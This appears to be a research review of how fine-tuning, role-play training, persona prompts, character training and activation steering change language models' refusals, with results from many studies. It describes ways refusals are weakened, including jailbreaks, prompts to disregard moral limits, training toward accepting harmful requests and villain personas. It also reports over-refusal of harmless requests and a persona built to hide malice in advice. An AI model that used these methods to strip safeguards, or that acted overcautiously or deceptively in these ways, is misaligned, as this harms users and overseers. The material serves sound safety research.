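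The bottom row is surprising because adding the safety prompt made harmful replies more common in the model trained with it. The prompt lowered the log-odds of a harmful reply by 2.4 in the model trained without it, but raised them by 1.1 in the model trained with it. Training therefore changed the prompt's effect, whereas the simplest model of prompting and training assumes that their effects add. Perhaps the model learned to treat the safety prompt as a cue for plain, obliging answers because the prompt preceded thousands of them in training, though Lyu and colleagues say that they do not understand the mechanism well. Switching to a different safety prompt did not solve the problem.

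GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a similar pattern. Before mathematics training, its harmful rate was 27.25% without a safety prompt and 0.75% with one. After training without the prompt, the rate was 22.75% without the prompt in use and 4.5% with it. When the prompt was present in both training and use, the rate was 27%. The mathematics training therefore mainly weakened the model's response to the safety prompt and did not increase its harmful rate without one.

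On OpenOrca, a large general instruction dataset, the prompt cut Llama's rate from 36.25% to 2.5%. On ChatDoctor, a collection of medical conversations, there was little damage to repair, since no combination of prompts gave a rate above 3.8%. Medical data did serious damage in Li's experiments, however, so a dataset's subject is not a reliable guide to how much damage it will do.

Ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals by accident. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how far a prompt can counter training that aims to remove them. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to accept harmful requests without a system prompt. They then tested both the trained model and the original with no prompt, with a safety prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests, and with a contrary prompt telling it to accept them.

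| Harmful requests accepted | No prompt | Safety prompt | Contrary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B | 0% | 0% | 76.1% |
| After training towards acceptance | 100% | 26.2% | 100% |

The safety prompt made the fine-tuned model, which had accepted every request, refuse about three-quarters of them. The original model had refused every request, and it still refused 23.9% when directly instructed to accept them. Each prompt closed most, but not all, of the gap between the two models' behaviour.

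Rates of 0% and 100% have no finite log-odds, so they are treated here as below 1% and above 99%. On that basis, the safety prompt lowered the trained model's log-odds of acceptance by at least 5.6, and the contrary prompt raised the original model's by at least 5.7. Both effects are much larger than the one Xie's team found for a safety prompt, although their prompt was a general request for safety, not an order to refuse. Training had a still larger effect, raising acceptance from under 1% to over 99%, a change of more than 9 in log-odds.

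This grid is consistent with the effects of prompt and training adding together, but it can't confirm that they do. Four of the six figures are at 0% or 100%, where a further push in the same direction can't change them. Lyu's figures mostly avoid those extremes, and they show that the effects don't add when the prompt was part of the training.

The experiment also covers only one model, with four billion weights, and one wording of each prompt. Its training target is far more extreme than anything a business customising a chatbot would choose. The results from Lyu and colleagues are a better guide for such a business. In those results, between 1% and 5% of replies were harmful when a safety prompt was added after training. Zhao and colleagues use their grid mainly to introduce a broader theory about a default persona that persists under every prompt.

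### Keeping refusals during training

Developers can also try to prevent the damage, most obviously by mixing examples of refusals into the training data. When Qi and colleagues did this while fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset, the harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% to 19.7% at best, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. Doubling the number of safety examples brought no further improvement.

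Lyu and colleagues had more success when they added 2,483 harmful requests with safe answers to the mathematics data. Without a safety prompt, Llama's rate of harmful replies fell from 11% to 0.25%. But the added examples closely resembled the test requests, since both were mostly single-sentence demands. The team therefore wrote 100 requests that start like a school mathematics problem and end by asking for a social media post encouraging something dangerous. The original model gave harmful replies to 4% of these, the model fine-tuned without safety examples to 22%, and the model fine-tuned with them to 14%. Adding the safety prompt at use lowered the last figure to 4%. Refusal examples seem to protect best against requests that look like them, and a safety prompt can help with some of the others. The quick recovery that Guo's team reported with ten examples may have the same limit, because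 the team measured it with direct requests.

Another approach is to restrict how far training can move the weights, which LoRA does as a side effect. In tests by Guo and colleagues using a small sample of Alpaca, Llama's rate of unsafe replies fell from 6.2% to 2.4% with LoRA but rose to 75.4% when all the weights were trained. With fifty times as much data, the rate under LoRA rose to 44.8% for Llama but was only 9.1% for Qwen. LoRA also kept general knowledge nearly intact, with Llama scoring 65% on MMLU, compared with 28% after full training.

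Researchers have since designed many stricter versions. *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024) describes Safe LoRA, which projects the added weights from selected layers onto directions associated with safety. The 2024 work on the first few tokens proposed a training loss that keeps the start of each reply close to the original model's. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) cites about ten more methods for choosing data, editing updates or repairing the weights afterwards.

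They share the problem that a direction that looks safe at the start of training may not stay safe. According to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), updates for an unrelated task can start at right angles to the directions that affect refusals, then curve into them as training continues. This would fit with LoRA's protection fading as the amount of data increased.

The training objective might matter too. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six objectives on the same tasks, all with LoRA: SFT, DPO, SFT with a KL penalty, ORPO, conditional fine-tuning and inoculation prompting. ORPO combines SFT with a preference for safe replies over unsafe ones, and conditional fine-tuning labels examples as safe or unsafe. Inoculation prompting requests an unwanted behaviour in some training prompts, in the hope that the model will tie the behaviour to the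 request and not adopt it generally. The team tested refusals only with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

With little training, the six objectives left models about equally vulnerable to jailbreaks. With more, vulnerability rose fastest under SFT and DPO in the main comparison, which used Llama-3.1-8B and school mathematics. At the largest training budget, jailbreaks succeeded 8.7% of the time against the ORPO model and 9.3% of the time against the model trained with inoculation prompting. The inoculated model solved 73.5% of the mathematics problems, compared with 60.0% for the ORPO model.

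The averages across all budgets and jailbreaks give less reason to prefer any objective. On mathematics they range from 6.8% for ORPO to 11.5% for the KL penalty, which did worst even though the paper recommends it for limiting vulnerability. On the other three tasks, every average lies between 10.8% and 12.4%, with margins of error close to two points. The training data also differed slightly, because ORPO and DPO had unsafe replies as rejected examples and SFT did not. Those examples can't be enough on their own to prevent deterioration, since DPO had them and still deteriorated. Like ORPO, the KL penalty did prevent the rise in the model's agreement with manipulative and narcissistic statements that appeared after long training with SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting.

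The strongest case of refusals surviving fine-tuning comes from reinforcement learning. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen2.5 models trained on mathematics and code with rewards based on checks a program can run, such as whether the answer is right. Across five sets of harmful requests, these models became no less safe, and some became safer. Cho, Song and colleagues therefore disagree with Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), who describe the loss of safety as an inevitable result of fine-tuning for new abilities in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*.

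Their theory explains why this is possible. It groups the possible replies to a request x into patterns r. If g(r) is the chance that a pattern earns the reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty, the ideal result of training is

p*(r | x) = p_ref(r | x) · exp(g(r)/β) / Z,

where p_ref is the starting model and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the starting model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time and answers it 10% of the time. If neither reply earns a reward, the exponential factor is the same for both, Z cancels it, and the model still refuses 90% of the time. If answering earned even 0.1 more reward on average and β were 0.1, the factor for answering would be e, or about 2.7, and the model would answer 23% of the time. Safety therefore changes only to the extent that the reward favours safer or less safe replies, and a mathematics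 checker has no such preference.

The formula describes the best solution for each request separately. A real model uses the same weights for all requests, so mathematics training could still disturb its replies to harmful ones, and only experiments can show whether it does. The supervised models in Cho and colleagues' comparison came from other groups and had different training data, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. The KL penalty probably isn't the main reason for the difference, given how it performed in Vennemeyer's tests. In reinforcement learning, as in the gentler of Fraser's experiments, the model trains on text it wrote itself.

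## Training a model to play ninety-five characters

Role-play fine-tuning trains a model on dialogue written for a particular character, so that it answers every request, even one for a recipe, in that character's voice. Character chatbots depend on this method, but depending on the character, it can weaken refusals more than the general instruction data described above. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate copy of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct for each of 95 characters. The average role-play score rose from 19.62 to 27.32. On AdvBench, a set of 520 plainly harmful requests, the average refusal rate fell from 98.46% to 74.78%, which means the share of requests not refused rose from about one in 65 to about one in four.

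### The characters' lines

The training data came from RoleBench, which Wang, Peng and colleagues built from film and television scripts (*RoleLLM*, 2023). It has 95 English-speaking characters and five Chinese ones. GPT-4 answered about 1,500 general English instructions in the voice of each English character, and GPT-3.5 wrote further questions and answers about each character's life and expertise. In one example, Hannibal Lecter counts the items in a list of three fruits and compliments the selection.

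The training data would probably have weakened refusals whichever characters the model played. The general instructions came partly from Alpaca, and fine-tuning on Alpaca had already weakened refusals in experiments by Qi's team. Wang and colleagues also removed replies in which a character declined to answer or the speaker admitted to being an AI. Li's team had found that deleting phrases such as "as an AI" from a harmless dataset could make a model trained on it much less safe. Zhao and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same instructions with ordinary answers, so their average loss of refusals combines the effect of playing a character with the effect of training on data in which every request gets an answer.

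The role-play score averages two measures of word overlap with reference answers, one using plain answers to general instructions and the other using answers about the character's own life. RoleBench has a third measure, for speaking style, but Zhao's team left it out because each model played only one character. The score is therefore weak evidence of whether the model sounds like Gaston, the vain hunter in *Beauty and the Beast*. Some of the increase may also reflect shorter answers, since training cut replies off at 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words.

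GPT-4o counted a reply as a refusal if it explicitly rejected the request. This rule works poorly for characters. Asked what would happen if the user gave their mother bleach to drink, the original Llama warned of burns and death and advised calling emergency services. The model trained as Gaston laughed and boasted that no one drinks like Gaston. Neither reply is an explicit refusal, but the first is a good answer and the second is a callous joke with no information. SORRY-Bench's stricter rule would probably not count the joke as engagement. A fall in explicit refusals may therefore overstate how much harmful help a comic villain gives.

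### The missing half of the prompt comparison

Putting a character's description in the system prompt takes much less compute than training. In Llama, it raised the role-play score from 19.62 to 21.49, about a quarter of the gain from training. Zhao and colleagues did not report a refusal rate under that prompt, so it is unclear whether prompting preserved more refusals than training did.

They did report refusals for a harsher prompt, which combined the character's description with instructions to disregard moral and legal limits. On BeaverTails, a collection of harmful requests in 14 categories, this prompt lowered Llama's refusal rate from 91.40% to 63.30%. Ordinary training on ten of the characters, with no such instructions, lowered it to 69.31%. Training on dialogue that consisted largely of everyday tasks thus reduced refusals almost as much as a prompt that asked for unsafe behaviour,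 though the two averages may cover different sets of characters.

### Why villains lose more refusals

Of the ten characters sampled for closer study, Zhao's team judged four to be broadly good, four broadly bad and two hard to classify. After ordinary training, the model playing Freddy Krueger, the killer from *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused only 23.5% of harmful requests, and the model playing Gaston refused 44.7%. The refusal rate was 88.9% for the physicist Stephen Hawking and 94.0% for Queen Catherine, a shrewd but compassionate ruler. The average drop in refusals therefore matches hardly any individual character.

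These differences are better evidence that character has an effect than the overall average is, because the characters answered general instructions from the same pool. Training makes a character's typical replies more probable, and those replies reflect the character's attitude to other people as well as its vocabulary. A model can sound like a considerate character while declining to hurt someone, whereas showing less concern about harm can make it sound more like Freddy Krueger.

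The researchers looked for this in the data by reading the examples that their method, described below, marked as risky. Gaston's risky lines were more abrasive and exaggerated than the rest of his dialogue. Hawking's risky lines were those that showed the least of his personality, which suggests that playing Hawking well helped preserve refusals.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of villainy from the effect of a theatrical way of speaking. Freddy and Gaston both speak very differently from a chatbot, while a physicist explaining something does not. Fraser's experiments had linked damage to training text that departs from a model's own way of writing. Po, the panda in the paper's title, is a kind-hearted hero, yet the opening example shows a model using his playful tone to excuse harmful actions. A useful test would compare a flamboyant but kind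 character with a quiet, courteous villain. The researchers also sorted the characters into good and bad themselves, and they acknowledge that the sorting is subjective.

A more controlled experiment also found an effect of character. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), Su, Zhou and colleagues had a model answer everyday questions about health, careers and car maintenance with an evil disposition. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on the answers, and trained other copies on advice that was merely wrong. On unrelated questions, the models trained on the evil answers expressed far more malice than the others, which expressed almost none. General knowledge scores barely changed after the evil training but fell after the bad advice, so a loss of ability can't explain the malice. However, the test measured expressed intent to harm, not willingness to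 answer particular kinds of request. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reported a consistent result, that refusal depends on how a model represents its persona internally.

### SaRFT

If the risk depends on the character, a fixed list of dangerous examples won't suit every character. Zhao and colleagues designed SaRFT (Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning), which picks out different examples for each character and limits how much the model can change when trained on them.

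It uses prompts to decide which training examples are risky. Let p₀ be the original model, x a request and y the character's reply in the training data. Let c be a system prompt describing the character, and u the same prompt with the unsafe instructions added. Each example gets two scores:

role score = log[p₀(y | c, x) / p₀(y | x)]

risk score = log[p₀(y | u, x) / p₀(y | x)]

The role score measures how much the character's description raises the probability of the reply, and the risk score measures the same for the unsafe version of the prompt. An example is risky if its risk score is higher than its role score. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reply has a log-probability of −40 with no prompt, −30 with the character prompt and −27 with the unsafe one. Its role score is 10 and its risk score is 13, so it is risky. Both scores subtract the same −40, so the test is whether the unsafe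 instructions make the reply more probable than the character's description alone does.

The model then trains on all the examples, with a KL penalty on the risky ones:

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y | x) + λ Σ KL(p_θ ‖ p₀),

where the first sum covers every example and the second only the risky ones. The risky examples stay in the first sum, so the model still learns the character's voice from them. The researchers chose the penalty's weight, λ, separately for each character and model, so a company with hundreds of characters would have a good deal of tuning to do.

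The method marked 40.4% of Freddy Krueger's examples as risky, 41.3% of Gaston's, 27.2% of Queen Catherine's and 19.7% of Hawking's. The two villains had the largest shares, but the shares don't match the order of all four characters by refusals lost. Freddy lost more refusals than Gaston despite a slightly smaller share of risky examples, and Queen Catherine kept more than Hawking despite a larger share.

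The table shows averages for the ten characters when all the weights were trained. Refusal rates combine results on AdvBench, BeaverTails and the 330 requests that Qi's team wrote.

| Model | Measure | Before training | Ordinary training | SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | Refusals | 95.06% | 72.97% | 87.08% |
| | Role-play score | 21.50 | 26.62 | 26.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusals | 94.31% | 81.31% | 91.98% |
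| | Role-play score | 18.84 | 26.44 | 26.33 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Refusals | 98.10% | 91.44% | 95.15% |
| | Role-play score | 19.91 | 28.58 | 28.69 |

SaRFT prevented 64% of the loss in Llama, 82% in Qwen and 56% in Gemma, with almost no change in the role-play score. Gemma lost far fewer refusals than Llama from the same kind of training, so the effect depends on the starting model as well as the character. The largest model tested had nine billion weights, and the results may not carry over to the much larger models behind commercial chatbots.

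Most of the improvement on direct requests came from the penalty, not from the choice of examples. With the penalty applied to a random selection of the same size, Llama refused 82.86% of requests, achieving about 70% of SaRFT's improvement. Even penalising only examples that the method classified as safe gave 82.26%. Choosing the risky examples mattered more against jailbreaks. Llama refused 78.8% of jailbreak attempts before training, 46.1% after ordinary training and 62.5% after SaRFT, while the random selection left the rate below 50%. This may help reconcile SaRFT's results with Vennemeyer's experiments, in which a general KL penalty did little against jailbreaks.

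The other two models refused slightly more jailbreak attempts even after ordinary training. Zhao's team suspects that the models had become worse at reading the ciphers and code that some of the attacks use, in which case the increase was not an improvement in safety.

SaRFT had a similar benefit with LoRA, but it lowered role-play scores more clearly. Llama refused 83.3% of direct requests after ordinary LoRA training and 93.6% with SaRFT, while its role-play score fell from 27.62 to 26.38. The other two models' scores fell by 1.1 and 1.4 points. LoRA alone did not reliably protect refusals. Compared with training all the weights, it preserved more refusals in Llama, made little difference in Qwen and preserved fewer in Gemma (85.7% compared with 91.4%).

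Another method, ROSE, needs no further training. As the fine-tuned model writes, ROSE lowers the probability of words that a prompt asking for unsafe behaviour would make more likely. It brought Llama's refusals back to 94.5%, nearly the original rate, so role-play training had not erased the ability to refuse. But it also removed more than half of the improvement in role-play.

The paper has no test of over-refusal. The published rates also aren't broken down by content category, so they can't show whether a model playing a killer answers more questions about violence but still refuses as many about fraud.

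### Characters assigned by a prompt

An older study, *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023), used the system prompt to assign 90 personas to the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. The researchers asked it for mostly negative remarks about countries, religions, professions and other subjects, and recorded how often it complied. An automated scorer rated the toxicity of the replies from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept the highest of five ratings for each combination of persona and subject.

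| Persona | Share of requests answered | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 0.11 |
| A good person | 17% | 0.06 |
| A normal person | 38% | 0.14 |
| A bad person | 96% | 0.62 |
| Dictators (average of 15) | 86% | 0.40 |

The worst personas raised toxicity to nearly six times the default. Even the persona "a normal person" made the model almost three times as likely to answer, perhaps because a person, unlike an AI assistant, has no policy about such remarks. OpenAI has replaced that model many times, so the figures are of historical interest, but they show that a character's traits affected refusals before anyone trained a model on the character's lines.

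Newer models respond less uniformly to prompted characters, which make them more permissive but also give them new reasons to decline. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) used system prompts to assign eight RoleBench characters, including Gaston and Queen Catherine, to seven models from the Gemma, Qwen, Nemotron and Gemini families. On XSTest, models with a character followed more of the harmful requests than the same models without one, in every category except discrimination. They also refused more of the harmless requests, especially those for information about real or fictional people. For example, Gemini would say where Minnie Mouse lives when it had no character, but refused when playing the sarcastic teenager Juno MacGuff.

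In-character evasions also complicate these results. When a user asked how to shoot a local politician, a small Gemma model playing Michael Scott, the hapless manager from *The Office*, talked about exposing the politician's lack of connection with the public. The scoring rule counted evasions like this as answers because it treated everything except an explicit refusal as an answer. The differences between characters and ordinary models shrank as conversations grew longer, so a single-request test measures the effect of a prompted character near its strongest.

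Prompted models also have trouble with villains. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that models portray characters less faithfully the less moral those characters are, and that models with strong safety training have the most difficulty. Safety training seems to interfere with the role when a prompt assigns it. Fine-tuning on a villain's dialogue changes the weights that cause this interference, which may be why it makes the portrayal more convincing and weakens refusals.

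These prompt studies can't supply the figure missing from Zhao and colleagues' work, because they used different models and requests. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) came closer by using both prompting and training to give the same model the same character, though the character was the opposite of a villain. They had a language model invent a kind, honest and polite person who is good at almost everything. They either described this person in a system prompt or trained the model on the person's answers to personality questionnaires, value surveys and everyday dilemmas. The trained version is close to character training, which changes the model's default persona and not just a part it plays. Its training data also contained some refusals of harmful requests, so for comparison the researchers trained another copy of the model on the same requests with ordinary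 refusals, mixed with general conversations.

The results below are for LRC-4B, a model with four billion weights. The first column averages five test sets, including jailbreaks. The second averages three sets of direct requests, with the model forced to begin each reply by agreeing to help.

| LRC-4B | Harmful replies | Harmful replies after a forced agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.19% | 24.72% |
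| Character in the system prompt | 33.03% | 16.71% |
| Trained on ordinary conversations and refusals | 22.20% | 12.72% |
| Trained on the character's answers and refusals | 18.83% | 4.98% |

Training on the character's answers worked much better than the prompt, but the third row shows that the refusals in the data could account for most of that advantage on the standard tests. The character made a clearer difference when the reply was forced to begin with agreement, so the model could not rely on opening with a refusal. Pang and colleagues see this as a sign that the model had learned the character's values and not just a way to start a reply.

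The benefit was less reliable in models that already had a safety-trained persona. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, training on the character's answers raised the rate of harmful replies after a forced agreement from 22.5% to 28.6%, while training on the ordinary conversations and refusals lowered it to 17.2%. However, the version trained on the character fully answered 42.8% of harmless XSTest questions, compared with 26.4% for the other version.

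## Character training compared with persona prompts

Pang and colleagues gave a model the same character by prompting and by training, but they did not test how well either version held up when someone told the model to drop it. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) ran that test on 11 personas in three small open models. It also tested a third method, activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs. The trained personas were the hardest to remove. However, the study did not measure refusal rates, and its examples suggest that training mostly changed the voice a model used when it refused.

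Eight of the eleven personas mainly concern manner: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical and poetic. The other three involve values. The "loving" persona is gentle and supportive, "flourishing" tells hard truths and puts humanity's good first, and "misaligned" hides malice in advice that sounds helpful. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, in versions their developers had already trained as assistants.

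### From a list of traits to a trained persona

Each persona starts as a constitution, a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements. The constitution for the humorous persona includes the statement "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

The next stage is a form of context distillation. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, gets the constitution in its system prompt and answers a set of requests in character. The model being trained (the student) answers the same requests without the constitution. DPO then makes the in-character reply, y⁺, more probable relative to the student's plain reply, y⁻. With p₀ as a frozen copy of the student, the loss for a request x is

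L = −log σ(β [log(p_θ(y⁺ | x)/p₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(p_θ(y⁻ | x)/p₀(y⁻ | x))]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β is 0.1. Before training, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose, with invented figures, that training raises the log-probability of the in-character reply by 10 and lowers that of the plain reply by 10. The bracket is then 20, and the loss falls to about 0.13. The team also added a KL penalty and a small term that rewards the in-character reply directly.

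In the last stage, which the team calls introspection, the distilled model writes its own training data. It responds 1,000 times to each of ten prompts, such as a request to write its own biography, and holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. In one biography, the nonchalant Llama wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The model then trains on all 12,000 texts with supervised fine-tuning. Maiya's team thinks the texts teach details of the character that the constitution leaves out, but did not test why they help.

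To test how training affected traits beyond those listed, the researchers had each model choose one of two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, and adopt it without naming it. A judge model guessed the choice from the reply. Across 25,000 such choices, training raised the models' preference for the desired traits and lowered it for opposite ones, which the constitutions hadn't mentioned. The average correlation between the three models' rankings of about 150 traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution.

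### Activation steering

Each layer of a language model outputs a long list of numbers, h, for every token. Steering replaces h with h + αv, where v is a vector associated with some trait and α sets the strength. The weights and the prompt stay the same, and the effect ends when the operator stops adding the vector.

A vector for a character trait is called a persona vector. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) says the usual way to make one is to collect replies that show the trait and replies that don't, average the model's internal states in each group, and subtract the second average from the first. Subtracting the vector from the model's internal states suppresses the trait. Developers can also monitor a model by checking whether its internal states have moved in the vector's direction.

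Maiya and colleagues made each vector from a whole constitution instead of a single trait, and set the strength by trial and error, settling on 0.7 for Llama, 4 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma. The scale of internal signals differs between models, so Gemma's higher figure doesn't mean it needed far more steering, and a setting for one model can't be reused for another. *VSPO* (2026) notes that results also depend on the choice of layer and on how the vector was made, and that one vector can affect several attributes at once.

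A model's persona can affect whether it refuses requests. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, steering Llama-3.1-8B towards a compliant persona cut its refusal rate on 313 harmful requests from 97% to 2%. But more than half of the steered replies were incoherent, which means much of the drop came from damage to the model rather than increased compliance.

### Telling the models to drop the role

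For the main durability test, Maiya and colleagues took 500 ordinary requests and added one of eight instructions to leave the role, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." A small classifier predicted which of the 11 personas each reply came from. Its F1 score, which accounts for false alarms and misses, is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0.09 for random ones.

Personas assigned by system prompt broke most easily, and the models often went back to sounding like the usual assistant. Steering held up much better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. Training had the highest average score across the models, and the full method did better than distillation alone.

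The test is somewhat unfair to prompting, because some of the instructions mean different things to different models. An instruction to respond in the way that "feels most like you" tells a prompted model to drop its persona. For a trained model, the persona may be the normal way of responding, so staying sarcastic is arguably what the user asked for. Other instructions plainly ask for a neutral tone, and a model that stays sarcastic after one of those has ignored a reasonable request. The published scores average over all eight instructions, so they combine both cases. A company that wants a persona to survive manipulation would welcome a high score, but its customers may be annoyed if they can't turn off the sarcasm.

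The classifier has weaknesses too. It was trained on replies that the same methods produced for the same 500 requests, without the added instructions. Half of those replies came from the two fine-tuned versions of each model (distilled and fully trained) and only a quarter from prompted ones, so it had more chance to learn the fine-tuned models' habitual phrases. It also had no category for an ordinary assistant, so it assigned every reply to a persona. Human raters would have been a useful check. The large gap between prompting and training is probably real, because prompted models often fell back into a generic voice, but the exact scores are less reliable.

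A second test put a plain reply into the conversation. The original model answered a request, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the next reply. These are the classifier's F1 scores for that second reply:

| Model | Distillation alone | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

After distillation alone, the models were more likely to copy the plain manner of the first reply. Further training on self-written texts prevented much of this. The test left out prompting and steering, so it supports adding this second stage but doesn't show that training in general works better than those methods. It also used only a single follow-up, so it can't show whether a persona would drift over a long conversation.

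### Coherence and general ability

A lasting persona is of little use if its replies are incoherent. When asked whether vaccines are a way for doctors to make money, the Llama model steered to be sarcastic produced a stream of capital letters and absurdly long hyphenated words, while the trained version made dry remarks about YouTube research. To compare the methods more widely, Maiya and colleagues had GLM 4.5 Air pick the more coherent of two replies, and kept only verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the replies' order. The table shows how often GLM preferred the fully trained model.

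| Compared with | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Activation steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| Distillation alone | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

Gemma's 56.5% has a standard error of 6.2 points, so it may be no better than an even split. The team had the impression that Gemma exaggerates prompted personas less than the other two models.

The judge was also the teacher whose replies the models had learned to imitate. If it favours text like its own, this bias would inflate the wins over prompting and steering. The bias is less likely to explain the wins over distillation alone, because the distilled models had learned from the same teacher.

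The researchers tested the flourishing, loving and misaligned personas on five standard benchmarks. On each one, Llama lost 1.1 to 3.3 points with the flourishing persona and 0.5 to 2.2 with the loving one. Some of these losses, including those on MMLU, are within the margin of error. The misaligned Llama lost 13.5 points on MMLU, but its constitution calls for misleading advice, so some of the wrong answers may reflect successful training.

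Maiya's team concluded that only the misaligned persona noticeably reduced ability. This is roughly true of the average scores, but not of every test. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing persona and 47.4% with the loving one. Its score on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, rose by more than ten points with both. Such large changes in both directions suggest that the training changed more than the models' tone.

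### Manner and engagement

When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama replied that it couldn't help. Five character-trained versions of it also declined to name a seller, each in its own voice. The sarcastic one joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger and mentioned legal supplements, the nonchalant one wasn't comfortable with "that kind of thing", and the poetic one talked about rivers carving stone. Maiya and colleagues count all of these as refusals and conclude that character training changes manner more than content. Counting refusals by searching for set phrases would probably have missed some of them and shown a false rise in engagement.

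The DPO stage probably explains why so little changed in this example. If the teacher and the student both decline a request, their replies differ mainly in voice, so DPO mainly changes the student's voice. But if the teacher would answer a request that the student refuses, DPO trains the student to answer it. The effect on refusals should therefore depend on which requests the constitution leads the teacher to answer.

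The flourishing persona shows a small sign of this. When asked how to convince a doctor that an MRI scan was unnecessary, the original Llama refused to advise on deceiving a doctor, although the user had not mentioned deception. The trained model engaged with this harmless question, advising against skipping the scan and asking whether the user was worried about cost, discomfort or something else. *Character Training Induces Motivation Clarification* reproduces that persona's constitution, and several lines concern content directly. The model should read requests charitably, help with the legal interpretation of an ambiguous request, and give factual information about risky activities without promoting them.

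GPT-4.1 went through the distillation stage with the same constitution and about 350 examples. The original model tends to answer political questions with lists of pros and cons. The trained model described the death penalty as "deeply flawed and unjust", consistent with a line in the constitution about avoiding middle views. It also refused every request in a test that described training for total compliance, and in its reasoning it treated helping someone cheat on a test as a grave moral matter. The post's author considers the model overfitted, so gentler training might have had smaller effects.

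Other forms of character training have also changed the substance of a model's responses. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), a Gemma model became too cautious about favourable bets under all 12 constitutions tried, which resembles over-refusal. Its general knowledge scores hardly changed. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) found that adversarial training on personality statements improved safety even though the data contained no harmful requests. The training prompt mentioned the option of declining to answer, but that clause did not account for the improvement.

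The most direct evidence on refusals comes from *It's Just a Small Weapon* by Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026). They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on constitutions with five rules, including avoiding harm and preferring American companies and certain cheeses. Afterwards the model nearly always chose the American company and the listed cheese, which it had rarely done before. The original model already gave no harmful answers to plain harmful requests, and this did not change after training. When the requests were written in an unusual style, the original model gave harmful answers to 8% of them, and the character-trained models did so less often.

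The researchers then rewarded both kinds of model for answering harmful requests in that style. Halfway through this training, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of new requests, compared with 82% for the original model. By the end, the rates were about equal. A model trained without the rule against harm resisted for about as long, so that rule did not cause the delay. Putting the constitution back in the prompt did not restore the refusals. A trained persona can apparently include new preferences but do little to protect refusals against later training that rewards harmful answers.

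### Replications and side effects

The anonymous draft *Side Effects of Character Training* applied the 11 constitutions to Qwen 2.5 7B, both through training and as system prompts. Models judged one another's replies to moral dilemmas against each constitution, and a chess-style rating system converted these judgments into scores. Training raised the score for the intended trait by 156 points on average. Prompts worked well for humour and sarcasm but were much less reliable for other traits. For example, prompting with the mathematical constitution lowered the relevant score by 26 points, while training on it raised the score by 223.

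Training also had a side effect that prompting did not. The sarcastic model scored 140 points above the original on the misalignment constitution, compared with 115 for the model trained to be misaligned. The judges treated replies from the sarcastic prompt as an obvious performance. The misaligned prompt mostly failed, since Qwen kept giving ethical advice and scored higher than the original on goodness. These judgments come largely from the models under test, some of them trained to be malicious, so they are weak evidence of real harm. They do suggest that a developer who trains a playful persona should also test it for misalignment.

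The draft also tested trained models with contrary prompts, combining training for a loving, sarcastic or misaligned character with prompts for the same three characters. Training accounted for 78.5% of the variation in scores and the prompt for 21.5%. For how loving the replies were, training accounted for 95.2% of the variation, but for how misaligned they were, the prompt accounted for 57.4%. A loving prompt removed most of the misaligned model's malice. These percentages leave out interactions between training and prompt, such as the one Lyu's team found when a safety prompt backfired in a model trained with it.

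A trained persona may also depend on the kind of text the model is writing. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* tested ten of the published personas, excluding the misaligned one. In chat, the original classifier identified them with F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.94. When the same models wrote emails as agents, the scores fell to between 0.29 and 0.55. Models trained with distillation alone scored only 0.18 to 0.26, so the self-written texts still helped. Part of the drop may come from the classifier, which was trained on chat replies, not emails. The models may also have dropped the persona because they were writing business emails.

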